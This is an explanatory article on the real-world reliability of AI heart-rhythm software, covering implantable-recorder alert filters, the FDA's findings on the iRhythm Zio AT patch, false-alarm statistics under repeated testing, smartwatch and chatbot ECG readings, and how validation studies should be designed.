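The Abbott result comes from *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, in which only 39 of the patients had AF during the comparison with a Holter monitor. The third row is from Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms*. The reductions are smaller in routine use because clinics count all alerts, including the real ones. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* cites a 2025 study in which AI reduced the alert burden by about 20%, and *Continuous Monitoring with Implantable Loop Recorders After Cryoballoon Ablation* reports 21% fewer AF episodes to check by hand.

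The Scottish figures come from Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*. They followed 445 patients, almost all of whom had a recorder because of fainting, before and after the health service switched on Medtronic's filter on 25 May 2025. Alerts reaching staff fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. But the filter suppressed only 1,007 alerts. Without it there would have been 3,516, still 17% fewer than the year before, so something else caused that part of the fall. The second period may have been shorter, which would produce fewer alerts by itself. The paper describes 12 months on each side of the switch, but it appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months after the filter came on.

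The estimate of time saved is also uncertain because it depends on the time assumed for each alert. Alexander and colleagues multiplied the 1,007 suppressed alerts by a published figure of 11 to 13 minutes each and estimated a saving of 185 to 218 hours a year. At the 34 seconds Bisignani and colleagues measured, the saving would be nine and a half hours. The two figures cover different systems and amounts of paperwork, and the actual saving in Scotland may lie between them, but a hospital shouldn't plan its staffing on the higher one.

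Nobody in the Scottish study checked whether the 1,007 suppressed alerts were really false. Of these, 887 were for AF and 120 for pauses. In a patient who faints, a real pause could be the reason to implant a pacemaker. As a safeguard, Medtronic's filter lets through AF episodes longer than an hour, recordings that the patient triggered because of symptoms, and pauses in patients who rarely have them. These rules probably protect most of the patients whose alerts matter, but a clinic can't confirm this if its staff never see the suppressed alerts. At the pace of Biotronik's reviewers, reading every suppressed alert once would have taken little more than a working day.

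## Failures that appear over weeks and months of monitoring

Even if software labels every strip of a long recording correctly, the labels don't help the patient unless the strips reach someone in time. Tests on single recordings can't reveal this fault, because it depends on what the device did on earlier days or on how the company handles its devices and paperwork. A clear example is the Zio AT, a chest patch made by the American company iRhythm.

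### The patch that stopped sending

The FDA cleared the Zio AT in June 2017. A patient wears the patch for up to 14 days while it records continuously. During that time, a small wireless transmitter, the gateway, sends selected episodes to iRhythm when the patient marks a symptom or software detects an arrhythmia. iRhythm alerts the doctor to the serious ones. A report on the full recording comes only after the patient has finished wearing the patch.

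The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) to iRhythm states that the patch could send at most 100 patient-triggered episodes and 500 automatically detected ones. After reaching either limit, it kept recording episodes of that kind but stopped sending them.

A limit of 500 episodes over 14 days allows about 36 a day. A patient with 100 detections a day would reach it in five days and spend the other nine without automatic alerts. The limit therefore had the greatest effect on patients with the most arrhythmia and those whose noisy signals set off false detections.

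In its inspection report, the FDA (2022) counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that were serious enough for a call to the doctor but went unreported during wear because of the limit. One patient had 32 minutes of sustained ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later. Two patients died. One had complete heart block and then no heartbeat. The other had ventricular tachycardia and then ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. That patient's doctor had asked for immediate notice of such events but heard about them eight days later.

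An alert might not have saved either patient. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, and the Zio AT was not an emergency alarm. Complete heart block sometimes lasts long enough for treatment, so an alert might have been more likely to save that patient. The inspectors called the patch a contributing factor in the death from ventricular fibrillation, though their observations are not the agency's final judgement.

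The 28 complaints are probably an undercount, because a doctor had to notice the gap to complain, and the labelling didn't mention the limit. A small alert appeared on the report when a patch came near the limit, but nothing explained what it meant or what to do. Patients couldn't tell from the devices that the patch had stopped sending, because the patch and gateway stayed dark and silent, just as the manual said they would when working normally.

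The limit mattered more because of how iRhythm marketed the patch. The FDA had cleared it for long-term monitoring of patients who were not critically ill and did not need real-time monitoring, for whom a complete report after two weeks was very useful. But iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients", for whom a report that late could be useless.

### Three more faults outside the reading

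Some recordings reached iRhythm's servers but nobody could read them because the patients' registration was incomplete. The company had known about this since at least 2017. The inspectors reviewed 39 examples, including some in which the doctor had asked to be told immediately about life-threatening rhythms. Some reports were delayed only by missing billing or insurance details, although the data already identified the patient.

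iRhythm also reused circuit boards from returned devices, and its process had no step to confirm that the previous patient's data was gone. It found the fault in April 2022, when the activation time stored on a returned patch didn't match the time that the gateway had sent. According to the inspection report, the old data could use up the new patient's transmission limit. The company had checked its manufacturing process only with new boards, so the check could not have caught this.

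In September 2019 iRhythm adjusted an algorithm in the device without applying for a new clearance, saying that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA replied that such a change could cause missed or wrong detections, and that the company needed clinical data to show otherwise. A study of the original algorithm is weak evidence of how well the device works for a patient who wears it after the change.

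These faults were also rare. After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints from March 2019 to August 2022 and sent the FDA 13 reports of possible harm or malfunction, about one for every 77,000 complaints. The FDA identified two more reports that iRhythm should have sent. A study of a few hundred patients before launch would probably have missed these faults.

### "A design limitation"

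iRhythm told the FDA that the transmission limit was a design limitation, not a failure to meet specifications, and that it would not add a visual cue. It said that it warned doctors when a patch approached the limit and offered a replacement. On the registration problem, it said that Medicare's billing rules required the information.

Both sides agreed on how the patch worked but disagreed about whether a device that works as designed can be faulty. The FDA said the design assumed patients would rarely reach the limit, but complaints showed them reaching it more often than expected. It also said doctors need to know about a limit before a patient reaches it. That seems right, since a doctor who knew could choose another monitor for a patient with very frequent episodes. The billing argument is weaker, because a company can withhold an invoice and still send the ECG.

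iRhythm did recall the product, in the sense of correcting its instructions. *FDA recall Z-0183-2023* (2022) covers the reference manual and an information pamphlet, and describes both the transmission limit and the registration delay. The FDA put it in Class II, its middle category, for products that may cause temporary harm or carry a remote chance of serious harm.

The FDA cleared the changes in October 2024. According to MedTech Dive (2024), the first of two clearances covered modifications that iRhythm had already made without seeking clearance, such as a new cellular chip to improve battery life. An analyst described these modifications as minor. A week later the FDA cleared further design changes and new labelling. MedTech Dive also reports that the FDA had made more observations in July 2024, and that iRhythm's regulatory and quality staff had grown from 20 to more than 100 in two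 years. Neither article mentions a change to the transmission limit. MedPath says that the updates were due to reach devices in 2025 and that the Zio AT was on sale in the meantime. According to Innolitics, the cleared use still excludes critical care patients.

The warning letter was still open in August 2026. In the *Q2 2026 iRhythm Technologies Inc Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Quentin Blackford said the company had finished its corrections and an outside audit and was waiting for the FDA to return. He also announced that the FDA had cleared a third-generation algorithm, planned for launch in 2027, for all of iRhythm's monitors. The Zio AT remains on the market. Lincoln (2026) reports in *What iRhythm Technologies (IRTC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the company has postponed its FDA application for the next model, the Zio MCT, from 2026 to 2027.

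### A small error rate, every day for a year

Repeated use can also cause trouble when the device works perfectly, because a low error rate on one test becomes a high one over many. If a healthy person takes n tests and the errors are independent of each other:

Expected false alarms = n × (1 − specificity)

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − specificityⁿ

At a specificity of 99%, one test a day produces an expected 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or 97%.

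| Number of tests | Expected false alarms, 99% specificity | Chance of at least one, 99% specificity | Chance of at least one, 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 0.14 | 13% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 26% | 3% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 60% | 9% |
| 365 | 3.65 | 97% | 31% |

To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%, the specificity would have to be about 99.986%, or one false alarm in roughly 7,100 tests. A developer would need about 21,000 tests on healthy people with no false alarms to show this with 95% confidence.

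Repeated recording also makes it much easier to catch atrial fibrillation (AF) that comes and goes, which is easily missed in a single ECG. But it makes software look better than it is in studies that run it on old ECGs to find out how early it could have made a diagnosis. The software has ten chances to flag a patient with ten old ECGs, so a fair study would also count the flags on ten ECGs from each person who never developed the disease.

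### The same people, again and again

In practice, errors aren't independent, because a false alarm usually has a cause that often persists. Some people have frequent premature beats or P waves too small for the software to find, and a badly fitted patch produces noise for as long as it stays on. The 1.4 million beats in a two-week recording are therefore far from 1.4 million independent tests.

Suppose that 1,000 healthy people test themselves daily. In 100 of them, premature beats cause a false alarm on 9.1% of days, and the other 900 have one on 0.1% of days. The average is 1%, which gives the group about 3,650 false alarms a year. If everyone had that same 1% rate, about 974 people would have at least one false alarm in a year. Here only about 375 would, and the 100 with premature beats would have about 33 each and together account for nine in ten of the total.

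A few patients also produce most of the alerts from implanted loop recorders. Hodson (2026), in *Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance*, cites a 2026 multicentre study in which recorders from several manufacturers produced many false alerts despite AI filters. The announcement promotes a second filter, sold by Implicity, that runs after the manufacturer's and removed up to 76% of false detections in published tests. If each filter independently discarded 2.6% of real arrhythmias, the rate estimated for Biotronik's filter, the two together would discard about 5%.

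Clustering also weakens the common safeguard of repeating the test. If 1% of people have a condition and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a person flagged once has a 48% chance of having the condition. If errors were independent, a second flag would raise that to 99%. If false flags came from lasting features of people's hearts, the second test would repeat the first result and the chance would stay at 48%. A different kind of test, or a person who can read the trace, is much better confirmation.

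Missed diagnoses cluster in the same patients for the same reason. Viz HCM misses about 32% of patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. If its errors were independent, three yearly ECGs would leave only 3% undetected, but a patient missed this year will probably have a similar trace next year and be missed again.

### Time in atrial fibrillation from brief samples

Doctors sometimes want to know a patient's AF burden, the share of time the heart spends in AF, for example to judge whether a treatment is working. A continuous recording measures it directly. Recording 30 seconds twice a day for two weeks gives 28 samples totalling 14 minutes, or 0.07% of that period.

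If the heart is in AF 10% of the time and the 28 samples fall at random, 2.8 would be positive on average, but anything from none to six would be unsurprising. There is a 5% chance that all 28 would be negative. A drop from three positive samples before a treatment to one after it would look like a fall of two-thirds, but chance alone could easily produce it.

Patients don't record at random times. A patient who has AF for two hours every night has a burden of about 8%, but readings at breakfast and dinner would show none. A patient who records only during palpitations might show AF in eight of ten recordings but have a true burden of 2%.

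Reading errors add to this, and more samples don't remove them:

Estimated burden = sensitivity × true burden + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true burden)

An algorithm with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would estimate a true atrial fibrillation (AF) burden of 20% as 19.8%, which is close enough. It would estimate a true burden of 0.5% as 1.5%, three times too high, and about two-thirds of the AF it detected would be false. Someone with no AF would appear to spend about 14 minutes a day in it.

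### Comparing a trace with the wrong trace

Monitoring often means comparing recordings to look for change, and the comparison can be wrong even when the software reads each recording correctly. If the chest electrodes sit one rib space higher at the second visit, the software may report a change when the heart hasn't changed. Posture also affects the recording, because the heart shifts inside the chest when a person sits up or turns over, which alters the voltages at the electrodes. Someone who replaces a patch halfway through a recording may put the new one in a slightly different place.

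Changing the ECG machine can make the QT interval appear to change, because commercial programs measure it slightly differently. If a patient starts a drug at one hospital and has a follow-up ECG at another, part of any apparent QT lengthening may come from the difference in software.

The earlier trace can also be the wrong one to compare with. It may predate a heart attack, have been recorded with the arm electrodes swapped, or belong to another patient. Some software chooses the comparison itself. *CARE-ECG* (Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a language model explains an ECG to a clinician. One component finds the patient's earlier ECGs and summarises what has changed. If there are none, it uses similar ECGs from the archive as "surrogate history".

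Comparing a patient's ECG with similar ECGs from other people may help to suggest a diagnosis, but it cannot show how the patient's own ECG has changed. A patient who has always had a slightly raised ST segment could appear to have developed it recently, and a recent change is one reason doctors suspect a heart attack. CARE-ECG checks its explanations by measuring how many of the facts it retrieved from guidelines and textbooks appear in them. This check would miss a false report of change because those facts concern ECGs in general, not the patient's past. CARE-ECG reached 84% accuracy on a set of expert questions about ECGs and 76% on diagnoses in a German dataset, but neither score measures how well it detects change between two recordings.

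Comparing an ECG with an earlier trace is safer if the software shows the earlier trace's date and source, and does not report on change when it has no earlier trace. Comparison with a correct earlier trace is still worthwhile.

### A score that moves when the heart doesn't

A neural network's score can differ between two recordings of the same heart because noise, electrode position, breathing and heart rate all vary slightly. The corrected QT likewise differed between the two recordings Hnatkova and Malik made of a healthy man.

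The main studies of EchoNext and the Mayo Clinic's network matched ECGs with heart scans from within 30 days, which tests whether the software's answers are right. But measuring how much a score varies while the disease is stable requires several ECGs from each patient during that time.

If a patient's scores vary around a steady average with a standard deviation s, then 95% of the differences between two recordings will fall within:

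1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8 × s

For example, suppose s is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.40 to 0.60 might look like worsening disease, but an unchanged heart could produce a change of up to 0.28.

A yes-or-no result hides this variation, and a small change in the score can reverse it. If the cut-off is 0.50 and the patient's average is 0.45, each ECG has a 31% chance of a flag. Two ECGs in a row would disagree 43% of the time, and five would produce at least one flag 84% of the time. A doctor who saw only "no" in March and "yes" in June would reasonably think that the patient's condition had changed. Averaging the scores of several recordings would help, but users of a yes-or-no device don't have the scores.

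### Why Tempus ECG-PH excludes serial monitoring

According to Hodson, Tempus ECG-PH, the pulmonary hypertension tool from August 2026, is cleared to look for signs that the average pressure in the lung arteries is above 20 millimetres of mercury, but it "should not be used for serial patient monitoring". It gives only a yes or no.

If treatment lowers a patient's pressure from 50 to 30, that is a large improvement, but both values are above 20, so an accurate result would be "yes" both times. A change to "no" could mean that the pressure had fallen below 20 or that the score had drifted across the cut-off. The tool is also only for people without known pulmonary hypertension, so it is not intended for patients who have already been diagnosed. Showing that it can follow treatment would take a different study, with repeated ECGs and pressure measurements in the same patients.

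A hospital that runs such software on every eligible ECG will also test its most frequent patients many times, without anyone deciding to. EchoNext's specificity for pulmonary hypertension was 81.1%, so a patient without the disease has a 19% chance of a false flag on one ECG. Over five ECGs, the chance of at least one false flag would be 65% if the errors were independent, and would stay at 19% if the same patients triggered them every time. The true figure is probably in between. A doctor who receives a flag on the fifth ECG should be able to see the four earlier results, since four negatives and one positive are a weaker reason for heart catheterization than the positive alone would suggest.

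## Readings patients get for themselves from watches and chatbots

Watches and chatbots give their readings straight to the patient, and nobody has to look at the trace, ask about symptoms or check that the patient understood the answer. A watch only picks one of a few labels for the heart's rhythm, but a chatbot will usually write a full report on any ECG, even one it can't read.

### What a watch can report

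A watch records one lead for about 30 seconds. Apple's software labels the recording sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm) or atrial fibrillation (AF), or leaves it unclassified. The Withings watch sorts recordings into normal rhythm, AF, other arrhythmias and noise, according to the review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*.

A recording can go unclassified because the signal is poor, the heart is too fast or slow for the software, or the rhythm fits neither of the main labels, a result Apple calls "inconclusive". *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, gives an upper heart-rate limit of 150 beats per minute for Apple, 120 for Samsung and 100 for Withings, and a lower limit of 50 for all three. It found that 15% of all readings were inconclusive, and 20% of those on the Apple Watch.

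Atrial fibrillation (AF) often makes the heart race, so the software's upper heart-rate limit can exclude people who have it. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* examined 1,093 recordings that 52 patients sent in after a procedure to treat AF. The watch labelled 119 of the recordings only as "high heart rate", and experts found AF in 68 of those (57%). The share would be lower among other watch owners, because these patients were already known to have AF and were more likely to send recordings with a worrying label.

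Watches can also send an alert when the light sensor picks up an irregular pulse. According to *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a review from October 2026, European and American guidelines accept a single-lead ECG as proof of AF only if a physician has reviewed it. Doctors shouldn't start anticoagulants based on a pulse alert alone.

### A normal label during a heart attack

None of these labels can show whether someone is having a heart attack. A watch records only one lead, and the ST-segment criterion needs at least two. Most people having a heart attack still have a normal rhythm, so "sinus rhythm" can be correct while a coronary artery is completely blocked. Someone with chest pain at night could take the label as an all-clear and wait until morning, but chest pain needs emergency care whatever the watch shows.

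Having more leads at home doesn't yet solve this. HeartBeam sells a credit-card-sized recorder that picks up the heart's signals in three directions and calculates twelve leads from them. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears 12-lead, cable-free home ECG monitoring system*, a cardiologist can review the result on demand. But HeartBeam describes the clearance as covering arrhythmia assessment, so a normal result doesn't rule out a heart attack either.

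### How accurate is a watch that sometimes gives no answer?

Apple's own validation study reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99% for AF. Results are much worse in patients with a wider range of rhythms. Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring*, recorded simultaneous watch and 12-lead ECGs from 483 British patients with cardiovascular disease. When unclassified recordings counted as mistakes, the watch had a sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity of 72.6%. Excluding the 97 unclassified recordings raised these figures to 84.8% and 91.7%.

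The paper concludes that the watch missed about one in three episodes of AF, but this figure combines wrong results with unclassified ones. The percentages imply that about 134 of the 194 patients in AF received the correct label, 36 received no verdict and 24 received "sinus rhythm", so about one in eight got a falsely reassuring result. An unclassified result was almost no evidence either way, since about 37% of the patients who received one were in AF, compared with 40% of all the patients.

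The watch was worse at detecting atrial flutter, which also raises the risk of stroke. The software looks for irregular beats, but flutter can be perfectly regular. Among 24 patients who had flutter or a similar rhythm with a regular heartbeat, the watch labelled 12 as sinus rhythm and one as AF, and left 11 unclassified.

The trace is often more useful than the watch's label. Cardiologists identified the rhythm on 74 of the 97 unclassified recordings, and their sensitivity for AF across all recordings was 95.4%. They were much less reliable on flutter and extra beats, which are hard to recognise in a single lead. The study used the first version of Apple's software, which could not classify rhythms above 120 beats per minute, so newer watches should leave fewer recordings unclassified.

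In practice, someone who gets an inconclusive result can try again. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing*, a study of 296 people at an Irish teaching hospital, scored Apple Watch recordings in three ways. It also ran a neural network on the same recordings:

| How the study treated inconclusive results | Apple sensitivity | Apple specificity | Network sensitivity | Network specificity |
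|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 96.1% | 97.9% | Not given | Not given |
| Counted them as wrong | 78.1% | 81.0% | 98.4% | 96.1% |
| Allowed up to three attempts | 92.2% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

Judging by the differences between the rows, about 18% of first attempts with Apple's software were inconclusive. If inconclusive results occurred at random, fewer than 1% of people would still have no answer after three attempts. The published figures suggest the actual share was 4% to 7%, so some people probably get inconclusive results repeatedly. For them, sending the trace to a doctor is more useful than a fourth attempt.

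### The software cleared in November 2026

The neural network in the Irish study came from PulseAI, a Belfast company that also helped fund the research. PulseAI (2026) announced on 5 November that the FDA had cleared its arrhythmia software for wearables through the 510(k) route. Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026) presents the software as a tool for healthcare professionals dealing with the growing number of recordings that patients bring them.

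The company's main claim is a 92% reduction in inconclusive results compared with Apple's software. On the estimate above, that is a drop from about 53 of the 296 participants to about four. The network also kept its accuracy when inconclusive results counted as errors, so its results on the difficult recordings weren't just guesses. However, the study was done at one hospital, the published results concern AF rather than other arrhythmias, and the comparison applies only to the Apple Watch.

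For now, a watch owner benefits from the PulseAI software only if a clinician runs the recording through it. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws*, reports that PulseAI plans to build it into other companies' wearables and into health record systems. Yesil also notes that FDA clearance isn't evidence that patients live longer.

### Young and healthy users

The studies above mostly tested hospital patients, many of whom had AF. An AF label is much less likely to be right for a healthy young watch owner. Suppose 10,000 people under 40 each record one ECG, and ten of them are in AF at the time. Even with the 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity that Apple reports, the software would flag about ten people correctly and 100 wrongly, so only about one label in eleven would be right. Among 10,000 people in their seventies, 500 of them in AF, it would flag 490 correctly and 95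 wrongly, so 84% of the labels would be right.

The actual specificity in young people could be higher than 99%, because they have fewer of the other rhythm problems that the software can mistake for AF. The largest studies, sponsored separately by Apple, Fitbit and Huawei, checked participants' pulses, but only 2% to 12% of participants were 65 or over. According to *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, participants wore an ECG recorder only if the pulse software suspected AF. Nobody knows how many cases the software missed, so the studies could not measure sensitivity or specificity.

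### Do watches prevent strokes?

Watches find more AF than usual care does in older people at risk of stroke. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) describes EQUAL, a Dutch trial that randomised 437 people aged 65 or over with an elevated stroke risk to six months with an Apple Watch or to usual care. Epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026) reports new AF in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the usual-care group (roughly 21 people and 5), or one extra diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that more than half of the cases in the watch group caused no symptoms.

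However, clinicians in the EQUAL trial reviewed each watch ECG within 24 hours and made the diagnosis themselves, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who buy a watch and interpret the labels alone. The control group may also have had silent AF that nobody looked for.

Finding more atrial fibrillation doesn't necessarily prevent strokes. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) concludes that wearables increase diagnoses and the use of anticoagulants, but that trials disagree about their effect on strokes and deaths. Some trials showed a benefit, but also more bleeding. The article suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may have the most to gain, because bleeding is a greater danger from age 75.

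That article came out before Heartline, a much larger American trial, had released its results, which were due in March 2026. *The Heartline Experience* reports that the trial enrolled 34,244 people aged 65 or over and gave three-quarters of them access to a watch. Heartline's results should carry more weight on this question than those of EQUAL, which was far too small to detect a difference in strokes.

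These readings could reduce or increase demand on the health service. GB News' *Giving an Apple Watch to patients with heart condition* reports a study in which patients with an Apple Watch were less likely to be admitted to hospital unexpectedly. These patients already had a diagnosis, so a reading could help to show whether their symptoms needed treatment. But a healthy person wrongly labelled as having AF has to see a doctor to have the label removed, and an inconclusive result can also lead to an appointment.

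The effect on anxiety probably depends on how long the person waits for an explanation. Participants in EQUAL had an answer within a day, but other watch owners may wait weeks. An American College of Cardiology guide advises clinicians to agree with patients in advance on which symptoms and arrhythmias to track. This should prevent some unnecessary recordings.

### Giving an ECG to a chatbot

General chatbots have done badly at reading ECG images. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven language models, all dating from February to May 2026, on 13 cardiology tasks based on records from a Shanghai hospital. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3.5 397B.

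The seven models did worst at reading ECGs, averaging 17.25 out of 100. The best model scored 20.15, which was 0.06 points ahead of the second. They averaged 86.38 at organising test reports into a summary and 45.24 at interpreting heart scans.

The score combines the share of the doctors' key points that appeared in the answer with a mark for overall quality, so it is not the percentage of ECGs read correctly. In emergency treatment, the quality mark was 52 points higher than the share of key points, because the answers sounded good but left out key points. For ECGs the gap was less than two points, so the readings were poor by both measures.

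The models averaged 17.34% on the benchmark's multiple-choice ethics questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and Li and colleagues accept that a faulty answer key could be one reason. The ECG task might also have hidden faults, especially since seven different models scored almost the same.

In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 2,381 ECGs and had another language model grade each diagnosis. GPT-5.1 Instant got 31.48% of the diagnoses at least partly right and Gemini 3 Pro got 13.40%. Six models built for medicine all scored below 30%.

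These results will date quickly, because developers have since released stronger models that may read ECGs better. In CardioBench, the models also had no tools and only one attempt at each picture. A chatbot that can run code might do better with a digital ECG file, because it could measure the signal with a program instead of interpreting a picture. Its answer would then be about as reliable as the program, and the patient would need to know that the chatbot had run it.

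### Why fluent text can describe waves that aren't there

A language model chooses words that are likely given the picture and the text so far. ECG reports are repetitive, and many mention a P wave before every QRS complex and a normal PR interval. If the model gets little detail from the picture, it will probably report these usual findings, even if the trace has no P waves.

A chatbot can know a lot about ECGs and still misread a trace. In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions about electrocardiography, without any traces, and it answered 82% to 88% correctly. A patient who asks a chatbot what atrial flutter is will probably get a good answer, and may then trust the chatbot to read a photograph of their ECG, which is a different skill.

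The general models often produced analyses that looked complete and used the right terms but contained wrong findings. Jin and colleagues blame the mistakes mainly on a shortage of good ECG interpretations in the training data.

Two generated readings in their paper show how this could affect a patient. One reported a normal ECG with no evidence of a heart attack or poor blood supply to the heart, although the reference reading listed possible signs of both. The other correctly reported early beats and a PR interval of 280 milliseconds, but it also reported damage from a heart attack and disease of the left main coronary artery, neither of which was in the reference.

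GPT-4o, which the researchers had tried as a grader, marked the first reading fairly leniently because it had the rhythm right. A patient could make the same mistake, since the pulse is the one part of the report that a patient can easily check, and if it matches, the rest seems more believable.

### Language models trained on ECGs

With ECG-R1, Jin and colleagues tried to tie each statement the model makes to a measurement. A conventional program first measured the heart rate, the intervals and the height of the waves in each lead of the training ECGs. The researchers then gave those measurements to a language model, together with thresholds and a reading order from an ECG textbook, to produce 30,000 worked examples for training. The order runs from rhythm through conduction, enlarged chambers and signs of a heart attack to the QT interval.

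In a second stage, training rewarded ECG-R1 both for the correct diagnosis and for mentioning the expected evidence at each step. Without the reward for evidence, its answers grew shorter during training and left evidence out.

ECG-R1 got 80.29% of the diagnoses at least partly right, compared with 74.70% for GEM, the best earlier ECG language model. The textbook method accounts for most of the gain. Accuracy was 74.32% when the researchers trained the same model on the same ECGs with examples written without that method. Four cardiologists also rated readings of 100 ECGs. They gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.34 out of 5 for freedom from factual errors, compared with 3.89 for GEM and 2.83 for GPT-5.1 Instant. However, GEM still did better on some standard tests of detecting abnormalities.

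A measuring program prepared ECG-R1's training examples, but the model generates the numbers in its reports the same way it generates the words. A QT interval in a report is therefore a prediction rather than a measurement, and Jin and colleagues say that QT estimates remain difficult. They also warn about rare but important conditions, because the second stage of training used mostly common findings. They intend the model for research and want qualified clinicians to check its output. The training pictures came from digital recordings, so the results may not hold for phone photographs.

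Other models answer questions about disease that nobody can see on the trace. Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-LLM*, a Munich project unrelated to the one by Ahrens and colleagues, trained a model on more than five million questions and answers about ECGs and heart scans. It reads the digital 12-lead signal, and the researchers intend it to help general practitioners when a specialist isn't available. They tested it on 5,442 ECGs that had matching heart ultrasounds:

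| Finding | Share of patients who had it | Sensitivity | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened left ventricle | 19.5% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.3% | 85.7% | 55.2% |
| Weak left ventricle | 17.7% | 78.3% | 42.4% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 6.2% | 78.6% | 24.2% |
| Fluid around the heart | 1.3% | 21.7% | 6.1% |

When the model answered "yes", it was right nearly four times in five for a thickened ventricle but only about once in 16 for fluid around the heart. It words both answers with the same confidence, so a user who hasn't seen the table can't tell which kind of question it answers well. A patient would be even less able to tell than a general practitioner.

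### What a patient can take from each result

| Result | What it is good for | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: "atrial fibrillation" | A reason to have a doctor review the saved trace, but not to start or stop medicine | A false alarm, especially in a young person |
| Watch: "sinus rhythm" | Some evidence against AF during those 30 seconds | AF at other times, atrial flutter, a heart attack or structural heart disease |
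| Watch: unclassified or inconclusive | A reason to sit still and repeat it, then send the trace to a doctor if it happens again | AF or any other rhythm problem |
| Watch: irregular pulse alert | A prompt to record an ECG | A false alarm |
| General chatbot: reading of an ECG picture | Questions to ask a doctor; the chatbot is safer for explaining terms in a report that a doctor has checked | Any heart condition, even if the chatbot calls the ECG normal |
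| Specialised ECG language model | A draft for a clinician to check | Rare conditions, a long QT interval or hidden heart disease |

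## What a validation study has to show

The accuracy figures for watches, patches and hospital programs come from studies of very different strength, from a developer's test on its own archive to a randomised trial that counts deaths. No single study can find every kind of fault, so a developer needs several, and it makes sense to do them roughly in order of cost:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can still miss |
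|---|---|---|
| Test on patients kept out of training | The software learned more than its own examples | Anything that differs at other hospitals |
| Sound reference standard | The answers match the disease, not just an earlier reading | Patients who never had the reference test |
| External validation | Accuracy holds with other patients and recorders | What people do with the answer |
| Study with the intended users | They do better with the software, and it rarely misleads them | How they behave on a busy shift |
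| Silent running on live patients | How many traces fail, how many alerts a day to expect | Users' reactions, because nobody sees the result |
| Trial that measures outcomes | Patients benefit | Rare harms, and changes in later versions |

### Patients in both training and test data

Hospitals often record many ECGs from the same patient, and those ECGs resemble each other. If a developer randomly assigns 70% of recordings to training, a patient with one of five ECGs in the test set has a 99% chance (1 − 0.3⁴) of having at least one of the other four in the training set. The network may then read the test ECG correctly partly because it trained on the same heart with the same diagnosis.

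The solution is to keep all of a patient's ECGs in the same set. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* for DeepECG, a pair of open-source networks that label 77 findings on a 12-lead ECG. They divided 1.45 million ECGs from 263,143 Montreal Heart Institute patients into sets for training (70%), choosing between versions (10%) and the final test (20%), with no patient in more than one set.

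Developers need the 10% set to choose among the many versions of a network they try. The DeepECG team did 670 training runs for one of its two networks. Choosing the best version by its score on the test set would inflate that score. If 20 versions all have a true sensitivity of 80% and the test set contains 100 cases, the best of them will usually score about 87% by chance alone.

The same mistake can happen on a larger scale with old public databases. Many networks have been tested on PTB-XL, a German collection of 21,799 ECGs recorded between 1989 and 1996, and a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on PTB-XL is tuning it to the test data. DeepECG has a milder version of the problem. One of its two networks was trained on 70% of the ECGs in MIMIC-IV, a public American collection, and the researchers counted the other 30% as external data, although those ECGs came from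 different patients at the same hospital. The other network never trained on MIMIC-IV and scored almost as well on the public datasets overall (an AUC of 0.980 compared with 0.981), so the overlap probably made little difference.

### Who decides the right answer

For findings that a trained reader can see, the best reference standard is usually a panel of experts who read each ECG separately, without seeing the software's answer. Experts who see the answer first will share some of its mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have a finding and the software misses ten of them. If blinded experts find all 100, the software's measured sensitivity is 90%. If the experts see the software's answers first and accept five of its ten wrong "normal" readings, they record only 95 cases. The software found 90 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 94.7%.

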